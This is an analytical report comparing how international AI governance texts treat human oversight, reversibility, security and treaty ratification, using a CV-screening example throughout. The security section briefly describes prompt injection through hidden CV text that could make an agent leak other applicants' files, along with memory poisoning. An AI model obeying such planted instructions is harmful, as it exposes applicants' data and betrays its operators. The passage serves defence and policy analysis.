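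The 2019 version of the OECD's principle had "capacity for human determination" where the current version uses the word "oversight". The G20 copied its principles from the 2019 version, so they have the older phrase. A search for "oversight" would therefore find the OECD's current principle but miss the G20's.

The 2024 revision also added that if a system risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways, mechanisms should be in place, "as appropriate", to override, repair or decommission it safely. The OECD explains in its background note that this should happen "by human interaction", but those words are not in the principle itself. An automatic cut-out that shuts down a faulty system with nobody watching would therefore arguably comply.

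UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation defines human oversight more broadly than the OECD does, including "inclusive public oversight" as well as oversight by individuals. It accepts that people will sometimes hand control to an AI system because the system works better, but humans must make that decision, and responsibility can't pass to the machine. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, states should ensure that they can always attribute ethical and legal liability to humans, and life-and-death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems "as a rule". That phrase allows exceptions, but the sentence doesn't name any.

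An employer could follow most of this without anyone reading the rejected CVs, as long as a manager had chosen to delegate the screening and remained answerable for it. But UNESCO adds that a human should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible or difficult to reverse. A job rejection is arguably difficult to reverse once someone else has signed the contract.

China's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence*, which a national expert committee issued in September 2021, entitles people to choose whether to accept an AI service and, at any time, to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system's operation. It also requires that AI always remain under human control. The wording is stronger than the OECD's because it omits the qualifier "as appropriate". But the norms don't explain how a person subject to someone else's system could suspend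 it. A job applicant presumably can't switch off the employer's software, and withdrawing from the interaction would mean withdrawing the application.

Later Chinese texts focus more on control over the technology as a whole. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 repeats that AI should always remain under human control. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, makes preventing a loss of control one of its principles. A state could thoroughly address the risk of systems that nobody can stop without giving individual applicants the right to a review.

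### How human review dropped out of the treaty

The Framework Convention is the only one of these texts designed to bind states, although it is not yet in force. Article 8, "Transparency and oversight", requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures" so that adequate oversight requirements, suited to the context and its risks, are in place for activities within the life cycle of AI systems. The phrase "human oversight" does not appear in the treaty.

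The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists many measures that can count as oversight under this article, including laws, ethical guidelines, codes of practice, audits, certification, tools for detecting bias, data protection authorities, consumer agencies, public consultations, technical standards, education programmes and protection for whistleblowers. A government could satisfy the article with these measures alone. The drafters "encouraged" states to include human oversight among their mechanisms but did not require it.

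The negotiators had started with something much more definite. Amoroso traces the wording through successive drafts:

1. In December 2021 the committee that prepared the ground called for a mandatory right to human review of decisions that public authorities take with AI.
2. The first draft, of June 2022, contained a right to human review of decisions that AI systems took or substantially informed, where these could affect people's rights and interests. It also provided, where appropriate, for the option of dealing with a human instead of a machine.
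3. By July 2023 the right to review had gone from the procedural safeguards. The option of dealing with a human remained.
4. By December 2023 that option had gone too. A mention of the importance of human review survived in brackets, which in a draft treaty usually mark words that the parties have not agreed.
5. The final text of 2024 has neither.

The Council of Europe draft of December 2023 also had a bracketed option for the preamble that would have recognised the need to promote "human agency and oversight" from design to decommissioning, but this was dropped too.

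The negotiators met in private, so the official record doesn't show who objected. Amoroso cites reports that the United States, which took part as a non-member, opposed any binding language on human involvement in AI decisions, and that others gave way to win signatures from outside Europe. The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly voted unanimously in April 2024 to ask for human review to be put back in, but it was left out.

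The remaining provision, Article 15, requires that people have "effective procedural guarantees, safeguards and rights" where an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. The explanatory report gives one example of such a guarantee, human oversight, which includes human review of a decision before or after it takes effect. Where appropriate, the system should have built-in limits that it cannot override and should respond to its operator. The people in charge should have the necessary competence, training and authority. The AI Act similarly requires this for high-risk systems.

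Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how to interpret treaties, a document that all parties accept as related to a treaty can count as part of its context. An explanatory report by government experts might qualify. But in this case, its drafters stated that the report is not an authoritative interpretation, so Amoroso treats it as a supplementary aid, for use when the treaty's own words are unclear. He finds Article 15 unclear enough to need that help. Because the passage uses "should", however, he concludes that human oversight is the preferred way to comply with Article 15, not a mandatory one.

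He sees a better basis for a duty in existing human rights law, which obliges states to take active steps to protect people's rights. AI systems make mistakes that a person would not, such as misreading a context that is obvious to any human, and a human reviewer can often catch them. If human review is needed to prevent a violation, the state may have to require it even if the new treaty does not. The argument is plausible, but it makes the duty depend on the right at stake and on how well human review works in practice. It would be easier to make for someone losing a disability benefit than for someone a private company declined to interview.

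### The wording compared

| Text | Who oversees | What they must be able to do | Stage | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Group on Ethics, 2018 | Users | Choose what to delegate; intervene or terminate | Mainly use | Where users think morality requires it |
| High-Level Expert Group, 2019 | Staff, managers, public enforcers | Intervene in each decision, monitor the system, or decide on its use | Design and use | Depends on the use and its risks |
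| European Parliament, 2020 | People in control, human reviewers, national authorities | Regain control; review and reverse decisions; check compliance | Development, deployment and use | Regaining control covers high-risk AI only |
| UNESCO, 2021 | Individuals and the public | Decide when to cede control; remain answerable | Whole life cycle | "As a rule", "as appropriate" |
| China's ethical norms, 2021 | People who deal with AI | Refuse, withdraw or suspend | Mainly use | None stated |
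| OECD, as revised in 2024 | Organisations and people that run AI | Exercise oversight; override, repair or decommission | Whole life cycle, but overriding mainly in use | "Appropriate to the context", state of the art |
| Framework Convention, 2024 | Bodies that each state chooses | Monitor, evaluate and guide | Whole life cycle, except most unreleased research | National security, defence, research |

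The Framework Convention has the most explicit exceptions. National defence is outside its scope. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, whoever carries them out, though other international law still applies. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. The exceptions in the non-binding texts are vaguer, which causes little difficulty for their drafters because nobody has to establish in court what "as appropriate" means.

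### Does oversight cover the whole life cycle?

Most of these texts refer to the life cycle or list its stages, but that alone does not show that they agree on oversight from design to retirement. The OECD's definition of the life cycle runs from planning and data collection through building, testing and operation to decommissioning. UNESCO's is at least as broad, and its text calls on "all actors in the AI system life cycle" to protect human rights, according to a note by the American Society of International Law. Parliament wanted its rules to cover development, deployment and use. China's norms have separate chapters for research and development, supply, and use.

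The documents agree less about oversight throughout the life cycle than their shared use of the phrase suggests. In the OECD's text, AI actors should respect human rights and democratic values throughout the life cycle, and oversight is one example of how they might do that. The powers that the documents describe in any detail, such as reversing a decision, overriding an output or suspending a service, apply only once a system is running, because a system still being built has made no decisions to review.

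Human-on-the-loop oversight is the clearest exception, because it includes intervention during design. For example, an employer's recruiters could object at that stage to hiring software that gives applicants points for an unbroken career, before it rejects any parents who took time off. But the expert group did not specify who should be present, what they should see, or whether the developer had to listen to them.

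The Framework Convention covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems, but it exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Once a developer releases a system, its design and development must in principle comply too. A company could therefore train a model without oversight under the treaty and have to account for that training only when it releases the model.

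There is wide agreement that somebody should be responsible at every stage, but the oversight passages in these texts don't specify who could halt a training run or on what grounds.

### Agreement, or a shared vocabulary?

Some readers see the common wording as real agreement. *EU and OECD Ethics Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence* (Gasparotti, 2019) compared the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines with the OECD's original recommendation and found no major difference, except that the European text was clearer and more detailed. The OECD reports that when it revised its principles, its secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, called them "a global reference point for AI policymaking" that helps different countries' policies work together.

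On this view, the vagueness is useful. The Framework Convention's drafters took their definition of an AI system from the OECD so that countries would use the same terms, but left each state free to specify it further. They also thought states needed some flexibility in managing risk because states know their own legal, political and cultural circumstances best. One country might oversee hiring software through its labour inspectors and another through its data protection authority, with much the same protection for applicants. Courts may also fill in the details over time. Stoyanova (2025) argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's principles, including oversight, can guide how human rights standards develop.

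Golpayegani and colleagues are more sceptical. They describe a pattern of "same terminology, different values", in which international bodies use the same terms for different normative commitments, and warn that the ambiguity makes it harder for countries to recognise one another's rules. Their examples are "trustworthy" and "human-centric", so the claim needs separate evidence before it can be extended to human oversight. Their coding provides some, perhaps unintentionally, because it records the Framework Convention as including human oversight, although the negotiators removed it.

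One way to test the two views is to apply different documents to the same case. Suppose software rejects a job applicant and she asks for a person to review her CV. Parliament's 2020 text would require the employer to tell her how to get a review. Under the expert group's guidelines, the employer could refuse if it had chosen human-in-command oversight and tested the software well. Under the OECD's principle, it could argue that some other safeguard was appropriate to the context. Under the Framework Convention, the outcome would depend on her country. Local application can explain why a labour inspector handles her complaint in one place and a privacy regulator in another, but it is harder to see how it explains why she gets a review in only some places.

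That doesn't show that the people who wrote the documents hold different values. A government may think human review is a good idea and still not want a treaty that obliges it to provide it. The timing of events in 2024 suggests this. On 3 May, weeks after negotiators had finished a treaty text without human review, the OECD's Council added "human agency and oversight" to its recommendation. If reports about its role in the treaty talks are right, the United States, which sits on that Council, accepted in a voluntary text an idea it had objected to in a binding one.

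## What the documents say about reversibility and security

The fullest statement of reversibility in these documents is three sentences in the voluntary code for robotics engineers that the European Parliament annexed to its 2017 resolution. Reversibility has its own heading in the code, and Parliament called it "a necessary condition of controllability". A robot would use a "reversibility model" to determine which of its actions it can reverse and how. Users could then undo the last action or a sequence of actions and return to the last good stage of their work.

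### How a reversibility model would work

Suppose a workshop robot does four things:

1. It takes a metal sheet from the rack.
2. It clamps the sheet to a bench.
3. It drills a hole.
4. It unclamps the sheet and puts it on the finished pile.

If a worker notices after step 2 that the robot picked the wrong sheet, the robot can unclamp the sheet and put it back. It has to undo the last action first, because it can't return a sheet that is still in the clamp. If a⁻¹ reverses action a, the robot undoes the sequence a₁, a₂ by doing a₂⁻¹ and then a₁⁻¹.

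If the worker notices only after step 4, the robot can still reverse three of the four steps. But if it reverses those three and skips the drilling, it will put a sheet with a hole back on the rack, and the next person will take it for a new one. Besides the undo commands, the model therefore has to record that drilling cannot be reversed, so that the robot goes back only as far as the drilling and then asks somebody what to do.

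An action can also become harder to reverse over time. Even step 1 is no longer easy to reverse once another robot has filled the empty slot in the rack. The code doesn't deal with this or specify who decides which actions count as reversible.

Whether control requires reversibility depends on what control means. Control engineers call a system controllable if an operator can steer it from any state to any other. The operator of such a system can return it to its earlier state after any action, so Parliament was right under that definition. But in the everyday sense, people control many machines whose work they can't undo, such as a paper shredder with an off switch.

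Parliament went further in the same charter's model licence for designers. Designers "should" build in kill switches, as far as "reasonable design objectives" allow, and "may not" deploy a robot without safeguarding the safety, efficacy and reversibility of its operation. Read literally, the second rule would ban the drilling robot. Parliament probably meant something milder, but the licence doesn't explain what. The main text of the resolution gives reversibility less weight, leaving it out of a long list of guiding ethical principles that includes beneficence, autonomy, justice and transparency.

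### Four demands that are easy to confuse

Take the employer whose software scores CVs and rejects everyone below a cut-off. One night a fault makes it reject 300 people it should have kept. "Reversibility" could then refer to any of these:

- undoing an action: the software moves the 300 applications back to the open pile, with the CVs intact
- correcting a decision about a person: one applicant complains, and a recruiter reads her CV and invites her to an interview
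- stopping or withdrawing the system: the employer switches the scoring off
- taking more care before doing what nobody can undo: a recruiter has to approve rejections before the software emails them

The software can undo its filing without anyone deciding who deserved an interview. Correcting a decision requires someone with the authority to reconsider it and a way for the applicant to ask. Switching the system off protects later applicants but does not help the 300 who have already received rejection emails. Those emails can't be unsent, so only the check beforehand would have prevented them.

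Documents after 2017 treat the four demands separately. The High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines have no heading for reversibility. Under technical robustness and safety, they call for safeguards that enable a fallback plan. For example, a system in trouble might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or request a human operator before it continues. The guidelines' assessment list for developers includes a question about a stop button or a procedure to "safely abort an operation where needed". Neither a fallback plan nor a stop button reverses what the system has already done. A separate passage on accountability calls for accessible redress when a system has an unjust adverse impact.

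*A framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020), a report by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, cites both the 2017 resolution and the expert group's guidelines. It names transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and responsibility as the principles that should guide a European framework. The 2017 resolution had applied reversibility to a robot's last actions, but in the 2020 report the idea appears in a passage on human review for rejected job applicants, where it applies to a decision about a person.

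UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation comes closest to a rule about irreversible effects, because it reserves the final decision for a human when the outcome would be hard or impossible to undo. It also says that if an AI application affects someone in a way that isn't temporary, easily reversible or otherwise low-risk, that person should get a meaningful explanation along with the decision. UNESCO wants people to be able to put their case to a designated member of staff who can "review and correct" a decision that affects their rights.

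The OECD's principle on robustness, security and safety provides for AI systems to be "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned". This differs from the 2017 idea, though it sounds similar, because it covers repairing the systems, not the damage they have done. An employer that fixes its scoring software has repaired the system, even if it never contacts the people the software had rejected. The OECD covers those people in its transparency principle, which calls for information that enables anyone adversely affected by a system to challenge its output but doesn't require anyone to answer the challenge.

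| Document | Undo an action | Correct a decision about a person | Stop or withdraw the system | More care before what cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament's charter, 2017 | Yes, through a reversibility model | No | Kill switches | General precaution |
| High-Level Expert Group, 2019 | No | Redress for unjust effects | Stop button or safe abort | Safeguards that grow with the risk |
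| European Parliament, 2020 | Only restores the system's safe functioning | Human review and reversal | Temporary deactivation | Stricter rules for high-risk AI |
| UNESCO, 2021 | No | Staff who can review and correct | Rules out some uses altogether | Yes, a human makes the final decision |
| OECD, as revised in 2024 | No | Information for a challenge | Override, repair or decommission | General risk management |

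### Is reversibility a shared principle?

Only the 2017 charter gives reversibility a heading, so it is not a shared principle if that means one that most of the documents name. The other four texts cover parts of it under oversight, safety or redress, some much better than others. All five include some way to stop a system or rule out a use, and four give affected people at least some help in contesting a decision. Only the UNESCO text explicitly ties extra care to irreversible effects, and only the 2017 charter clearly calls for the ability to undo actions.

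A system that people can override, repair and switch off is not necessarily reversible, although a defender of the consensus could argue that it is in every way that matters. In the case of the 300 rejected applicants, overriding the software stops the next rejection and repairing it prevents a repeat, but by then some applicants may have accepted other jobs and the employer may have filled the post. The documents that left out undoing therefore left out a real part of reversibility, but an undo function would not have helped much with those losses either.

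The way reviewers count principles hides the difference between overturning a decision and undoing a physical action. Jobin and colleagues placed "reversibility" under justice and fairness, where redress belongs. That category fits the case of the rejected applicant but not that of the drilled sheet, because redress cannot remove the holes.

One plausible reason reversibility dropped out is that Parliament was writing in 2017 about robots, which act by themselves. Later texts were often about software that scores, sorts or recommends and leaves the acting to people. A score on its own leaves little to undo. This would also explain why the idea came back once software started acting by itself.

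### Reversibility returns with AI agents

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a task in several steps using software tools, such as a mail program, a database or a web browser. The employer's scoring software produces a number, while an agent with the same job could read the CVs, reject applicants by email, update the personnel database and book the interviews.

Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, announced a governance framework for such agents at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's press release, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as guidance to organisations, and Conventus Law, a legal news site, classes it as non-binding. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which wrote the framework, published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies,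 and updated it on 5 June.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists reversibility as one of five factors that determine how bad a mistake would be. The others are the agent's area of work, its access to sensitive data, its access to outside systems, and the range of things it can do. Reversibility limits the harm from mistakes but doesn't make them less frequent. An agent that books a meeting on the wrong day can rebook it, while one that emails the wrong people outside the company can't take the message back. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse if it triggers later obligations, as when an agent enters into a contract. This covers the problem of the filled job, which the 2017 code left out.

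IMDA then uses reversibility to decide where people should focus their attention. It accepts that nobody can continuously watch every agent in a large organisation, and warns that people who approve too many requests stop reading them. So it advises organisations to require human approval at significant points, including before irreversible actions. Its examples are permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. An employer that followed these examples would have a recruiter approve rejection emails before the agent sent them. Neither the expert group's guidelines nor the OECD's principle gives such a specific answer for this case.

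Under the framework, organisations should also have procedures to take a malfunctioning agent offline and to limit how much it can affect in the meantime. If the people who approve actions are unreachable, the system should refuse by default. IMDA generally prefers hard limits to written instructions. For example, it is safer to withhold the delete command from an agent than to tell the agent not to use it.

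#### Sorting actions in practice

The most detailed example in the framework comes from Dayos, a business software company that replaced its own IT help desk software with an agent. Before starting, Dayos scored every type of request on three questions: how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. It then sorted the requests into three tiers:

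| Share of requests | Examples | Severity and reversibility | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Low severity, fully reversible | The agent, once the user confirms |
| 30% | Corrections to links between programs, failed connections | Moderate severity, partly reversible | The agent, after an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | High severity, hard to reverse | People only |

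This is close to the reversibility model of 2017, except that the company sorts the actions in advance and uses the result to decide how much the agent may do alone. But "fully reversible" is too strong for access requests, because withdrawing access doesn't always undo its effects. If the agent wrongly gives someone access to the salary files, an engineer can withdraw the access in a minute, but can't make that person forget the salaries.

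Reversing a mistake also requires someone to notice it. At Dayos, a reviewer checks a sample of the automated requests biweekly, so a wrong decision outside that sample could stand for a long time, even if it would be easy to undo. Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and cut its annual licence costs by $121,000. The example gives no figures for how often the agent was wrong or how often anyone reversed its actions.

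Tencent, the Chinese technology company, sorts actions a little differently for its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, which lasts for one session. It also needs approval to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), but that approval can be permanent for a project or a command. Because shell commands can delete files, approval for some of the riskier actions may last longer than approval for an ordinary edit. Tencent partly makes up for this with a monitor that can require new approval when a command looks suspicious.

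The framework has a recruitment example too. X0PA, which sells hiring software with AI agents, keeps a human check at shortlisting and at the final selection, and lets recruiters override the agents' recommendations. It trains recruiters to watch for cases the agents tend to misjudge, such as unusual career paths. The example doesn't describe anything a rejected applicant could do.

#### How visible are undoing and challenging?

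*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) also found this gap when it examined 63 public sources on AI agents: 46 research papers and 17 other texts, such as technical documentation and engineering notes. For each source, it recorded which parts of the control system around an agent were clearly visible to a reader.

| What a reader could clearly see | Sources out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent gets access to tools | 40 |
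| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| Where a person or rule can halt it | 6 |
| Checks by someone or something independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery after a wrong action | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

Shi and DiFranzo treat recovery and challenge as separate categories. An operator may be able to roll back an agent's change while the person it affected doesn't know it happened, has no reference number for it and has nobody to write to. Although their recovery category includes stopping an action and compensating for it as well as reversing it, only two sources clearly described recovery.

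These figures suggest that writers on agents explain what the agents can do much more fully than how to correct a mistake. Shi and DiFranzo chose their sources because they were detailed, which should, if anything, have made recovery easier to find. The figures don't show that 61 of the 63 systems lack an undo function, because the sources are public descriptions and a company may have controls that it doesn't publish. The table also isn't a count of what frameworks for agents demand, since the sources were selected for detail and only three of them are governance frameworks.

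They also say that a check that comes after a payment or a message "records consent too late", a point that applies to all the frameworks. The employer could log every rejection, show the log to a recruiter each morning and call this human oversight, but by then the applicants would already have their rejection emails.

### Where security stands in the texts

Security is far easier to find in the documents than reversibility, but they put it in different places. The engineers' code in the 2017 charter has a heading for reversibility but none for security, the reverse of what came later. The European Parliament's resolution mentions security in passing and in several senses. It says developers should build in "security and ethics at the outset", which refers to the product, and it lists "human safety, health and security" among the things that robots may put at risk, which refers to people.

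UNESCO distinguishes safety from security most clearly. Its Recommendation puts both under one heading but defines safety risks as unwanted harms and security risks as vulnerabilities to attack. The OECD lists robustness, security and safety together without defining them. In 2019 it asked only that systems not pose an unreasonable "safety risk", although the heading included the word "security". The current text refers to "safety and/or security risks".

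Other texts treat security as part of another principle. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the expert group called for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust. Security falls under robustness, as "resilience to attack and security" within the requirement of technical robustness and safety. In 2018 the European Group on Ethics had treated protection against hacking as an example of a system's internal robustness. The Framework Convention goes furthest in this direction, mentioning security in its article on reliability as something that a state's requirements "could include".

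These differences can change what a company checks. Robustness means that a system works properly under difficult conditions, whoever or whatever causes them. Suppose the employer tests its scoring software on 5,000 old applications, including some with bad scans or unusual layouts, and the software scores them properly. That is good evidence of robustness against accidents. But if none of the applicants tried to cheat, the test gives no evidence about how the software handles hidden white text. An employer that files the result under "robustness, security and safety" could easily believe that it has covered all three.

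### What security asks for

#### Resistance to attack

The expert group's guidelines are the most specific of the general frameworks about attacks. They distinguish attacks on the data, on the model and on the underlying hardware and software. In the hiring case, an attacker might add false records of successful employees to the training data, so that the software learns to favour a particular college. Another might steal a copy of the model and test CVs on it until one gets a top score. A third might break into the server and change the scores. A company can defend well against any one of these attacks and still be vulnerable to the other two. The AI Act later made cybersecurity a legal duty for high-risk systems.

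Agents add another kind of attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Hidden text in a CV could make scoring software award a high mark, but it could also make an agent send the other applicants' CVs to an outside address. IMDA also lists memory poisoning, where an attacker plants false information that the agent stores and uses later, and the misuse of the agent's tools and access rights. It recommends tracing how untrusted material could travel through the whole system, and it refers organisations to a draft guide by Singapore's Cyber Security Agency on securing agents.

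Two companies in the framework protect their agents in ways that don't depend on the agent recognising an attack. Terminal 3 runs its payroll with an agent that never sees salaries or bank details. These stay in a sealed part of the hardware, which also blocks any payment outside limits that the head of personnel sets each month. Stability Solutions has employees read outsiders' messages before they reach its public-facing agent. The company expects to drop this check as the agent becomes more reliable, and employees would struggle to keep up with thousands of messages a day.

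#### Prevention of misuse

Unlike most attackers, a person who misuses a system may be authorized to use it. A manager could set perfectly secure hiring software to mark down applicants who mention a trade union. Defenses against hackers would not prevent this, and might even protect the manager's settings.

The documents disagree about where misuse belongs. The expert group covers abuse by malicious actors under security. The OECD mentions foreseeable misuse in its principle on robustness, security and safety, but it also lists intentional misuse among the risks that human agency and oversight should address. Oversight seems the better place for the manager's case, since somebody has to look at what the software is doing and object. The 2017 charter's model licence for users prohibits them from turning a robot into a weapon.

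#### Protection of data

Almost all the texts call for protecting personal data, though often under privacy rather than security. The 2017 charter calls on engineers to keep private information secure and use it only appropriately. UNESCO's paragraph on safety and security defines attacks, then says that safe and secure AI will come from privacy-protective access to good training data. Such access may well improve a system's accuracy, but it offers little protection against someone who breaks into the server.

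Data protection can also conflict with reversibility. To reverse the rejection of a job application, the employer must still have the application, but storing more data so that decisions can be undone also leaves more for a thief to steal. The European Parliament included both requirements in the same code in 2017. Under its reversibility clause, users should be able to return to an earlier stage of their work, and the next clause, on privacy, commits designers to destroying personal data on request. The code doesn't explain what should happen when an applicant has her CV deleted and later asks for her rejection to be reversed.

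## Votes, signatures and ratifications of international instruments

The code with the reversibility clause received 396 votes in the European Parliament, but engineers do not have to follow it. Votes, signatures and ratifications show what governments and institutions were willing to endorse, but some commit them to far more than others.

| Instrument | Date | Who backed it | Resulting force |
|---|---|---|---|
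| European Parliament, robotics | 16 February 2017 | 396 for, 123 against, 85 abstentions | Asks the Commission to propose a law |
| High-Level Expert Group's guidelines | 8 April 2019 | 52 experts | None |
| OECD Recommendation | 22 May 2019, revised May 2024 | 42 countries at first, 47 adherents by May 2024 | Political commitment |
| G20 AI Principles | June 2019 | 19 countries and the EU | Political commitment |
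| European Parliament, AI ethics | 20 October 2020 | 559 for, 44 against, 88 abstentions | Asks the Commission to propose a law |
| UNESCO Recommendation | November 2021 | 193 member states, no vote | Voluntary, but states must report |
| UN General Assembly, resolution 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | No vote | Recommendation |
| Framework Convention | Adopted 17 May 2024 | 21 signatures, one ratification | Not yet in force |
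| UN General Assembly, resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | No vote | Sets up a panel and a dialogue |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Six companies and the US president | Voluntary |

### Two requests from the European Parliament

The 2017 vote was closer than it looks, because such a request needs a majority of all members. With 751 seats, that meant 376 votes, and the resolution received 20 more than that. By 2020 the United Kingdom had left the EU and the Parliament had shrunk to 705 seats, which lowered the threshold to 353. The resolution on AI ethics exceeded it by 206 votes.

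Neither result measures support for a particular principle, because the final vote was on the whole text. Much of the 2017 debate was about whether advanced robots should one day have their own legal status. A member who opposed that idea may have voted against the text without considering reversibility.

The two requests also had different outcomes. The Commission never proposed the robotics directive that Parliament wanted. The closest it came was a 2022 proposal on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025. It did propose the AI Act six months after the 2020 vote, but the vote was not the only reason. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, had promised AI legislation before she took office in 2019.

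### Agreement without a vote

No government voted on the High-Level Expert Group's guidelines. The Commission welcomed them on the day they came out, which gave them political backing but no legal force. According to the document, the group's members support the overall framework but do not necessarily agree with every statement in it. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* that he had worked on "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and that others had insisted on removing the phrase. The published text uses "critical concerns" instead. All 52 experts could put their names to the guidelines partly because the group had softened what some of them would have rejected.

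The OECD's 36 members at the time and six other countries were the first to adhere to its Recommendation. The G20's version followed a month later and extended the principles to six governments that had not adhered to the OECD's text, including China, India and Russia. The G20 leaders called the principles "non-binding" in their Osaka declaration.

UNESCO's Recommendation has the widest formal support of any general text on AI ethics. It is voluntary, but UNESCO's constitution, which is a treaty, requires member states to submit each recommendation to their competent authorities and report on what they have done about it. Reports are usually due every four years, and a government can meet the reporting duty by stating that it has taken no action.

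The United States was not among the 193 states that adopted UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, because it had left the organisation at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, but two years later the Trump administration gave notice that it would leave again. Under UNESCO's rules, the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, after which the United States will have no duty to report on how it applies the recommendation.

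The UN General Assembly can set up bodies and decide its own budget, but on most other matters it can only make recommendations. The United States led resolution 78/265 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it. The resolution covers only non-military AI and encourages states to promote human oversight, such as the review of automated decisions. The Assembly adopted it in the same month that negotiators finished a treaty text that contains no right to human review.

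Resolution 79/325 created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. The dialogue is a forum where governments and others exchange views and the co-chairs summarise the discussion, but it can't adopt binding rules.

Even this modest arrangement lost its consensus when the Assembly had to appoint the panel's members. It approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Assembly had already divided over weapons in December 2024, when a resolution on lethal autonomous weapons passed by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia was one of the three against. The Assembly has adopted general texts on AI without a vote, but the countries whose conduct matters most have sometimes objected to more specific ones.

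### How far the Framework Convention has got

The Framework Convention would create obligations under international law, so its progress is better evidence of commitment than any of the acts above. Agence Europe reported that the foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's 46 member states adopted it in Strasbourg. Adoption settled the treaty's wording but did not bind any state, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

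Ten parties signed on the first day, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. Eleven more followed over the next 21 months. The latest was Albania, on 15 June 2026, according to CADE's *Albania signs Council of Europe AI treaty on human rights and democracy* (2026). Of the 21 signatories, 15 are members of the Council of Europe. The other six are Canada, the EU, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

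No EU country has signed in its own name. A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, but the Dutch Treaty Database has no entry for France, Germany or Italy. The leaflet presumably counts the EU's signature as theirs. This is defensible because a treaty the EU has concluded binds its member states under EU law, but it overstates how many governments signed for themselves.

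The EU ratified the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on 15 May 2026 at a meeting of the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had first given its required consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this vote as approval of the EU's signature, but the EU had already signed in 2024 and needed Parliament's consent to ratify.

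The EU's ratification counts towards the five that the convention needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members. At least four more parties must therefore ratify. If the 27 EU countries continue to leave the convention to the EU, those three will have to come from the other 19 members. Fifteen of the 19 have signed; the exceptions are Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye.

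#### A false report that it is in force

Nobody had ratified the convention by 1 November 2025, and the first ratification, the EU's, came more than six months later. Some web pages nevertheless describe the convention as already binding. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) reports, in an update dated August 2025, that enough countries had ratified it for it to enter into force on 1 November 2025, including the United Kingdom, France and Norway. The Dutch database lists the United Kingdom and Norway as signatories that have not ratified, and does not list France at all.

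The convention is not in force in December 2026, even if the Dutch Treaty Database missed some recent ratifications. The database listed a single ratification on 23 October 2026, but it could have missed one or two from earlier that month. Its change log shows that it entered the EU's ratification on 3 June, 19 days after the event. The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after three months have passed since the fifth ratification. Even if four more states had ratified in October, the earliest possible date would be 1 February 2027.

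### What a party would have to do

Article 1, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, obliges each party to adopt or maintain "appropriate legislative, administrative or other" measures to give effect to the convention. "Maintain" allows a state to rely on laws it already has, and "other" allows it to use something weaker than a law. Later articles are more specific. A party must:

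- make remedies available for violations of human rights that result from AI systems
- assess the risks of AI systems repeatedly, and act on what it finds
- consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban
- have one or more effective bodies to oversee compliance, which must be able to act independently
- report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that

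These duties fall on states, and the convention doesn't give a rejected job applicant a court or committee to complain to if her government neglects them. Parties that disagree about what the convention means are to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, and any party can leave at about three months' notice. The convention still requires much more than the OECD or the G20 does. A government that ignored it would breach international law, and the other parties could confront that government with its own reports.

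#### The choice over private companies

The convention covers public authorities and companies that act on their behalf. For all other companies, each party must address the risks, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures" that fit the treaty's purpose. Each party must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

Only three signatories have declared how they will treat private companies. Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to them, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures without naming any. Norway has therefore committed itself to provide for oversight and remedies of the kind the convention describes when, for example, a private employer screens CVs with software. Ukraine could instead try inspections, guidance or a certification scheme. The remaining 18 signatories, including the United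 Kingdom and the United States, can wait until they ratify, so their approach cannot be inferred from their signatures.

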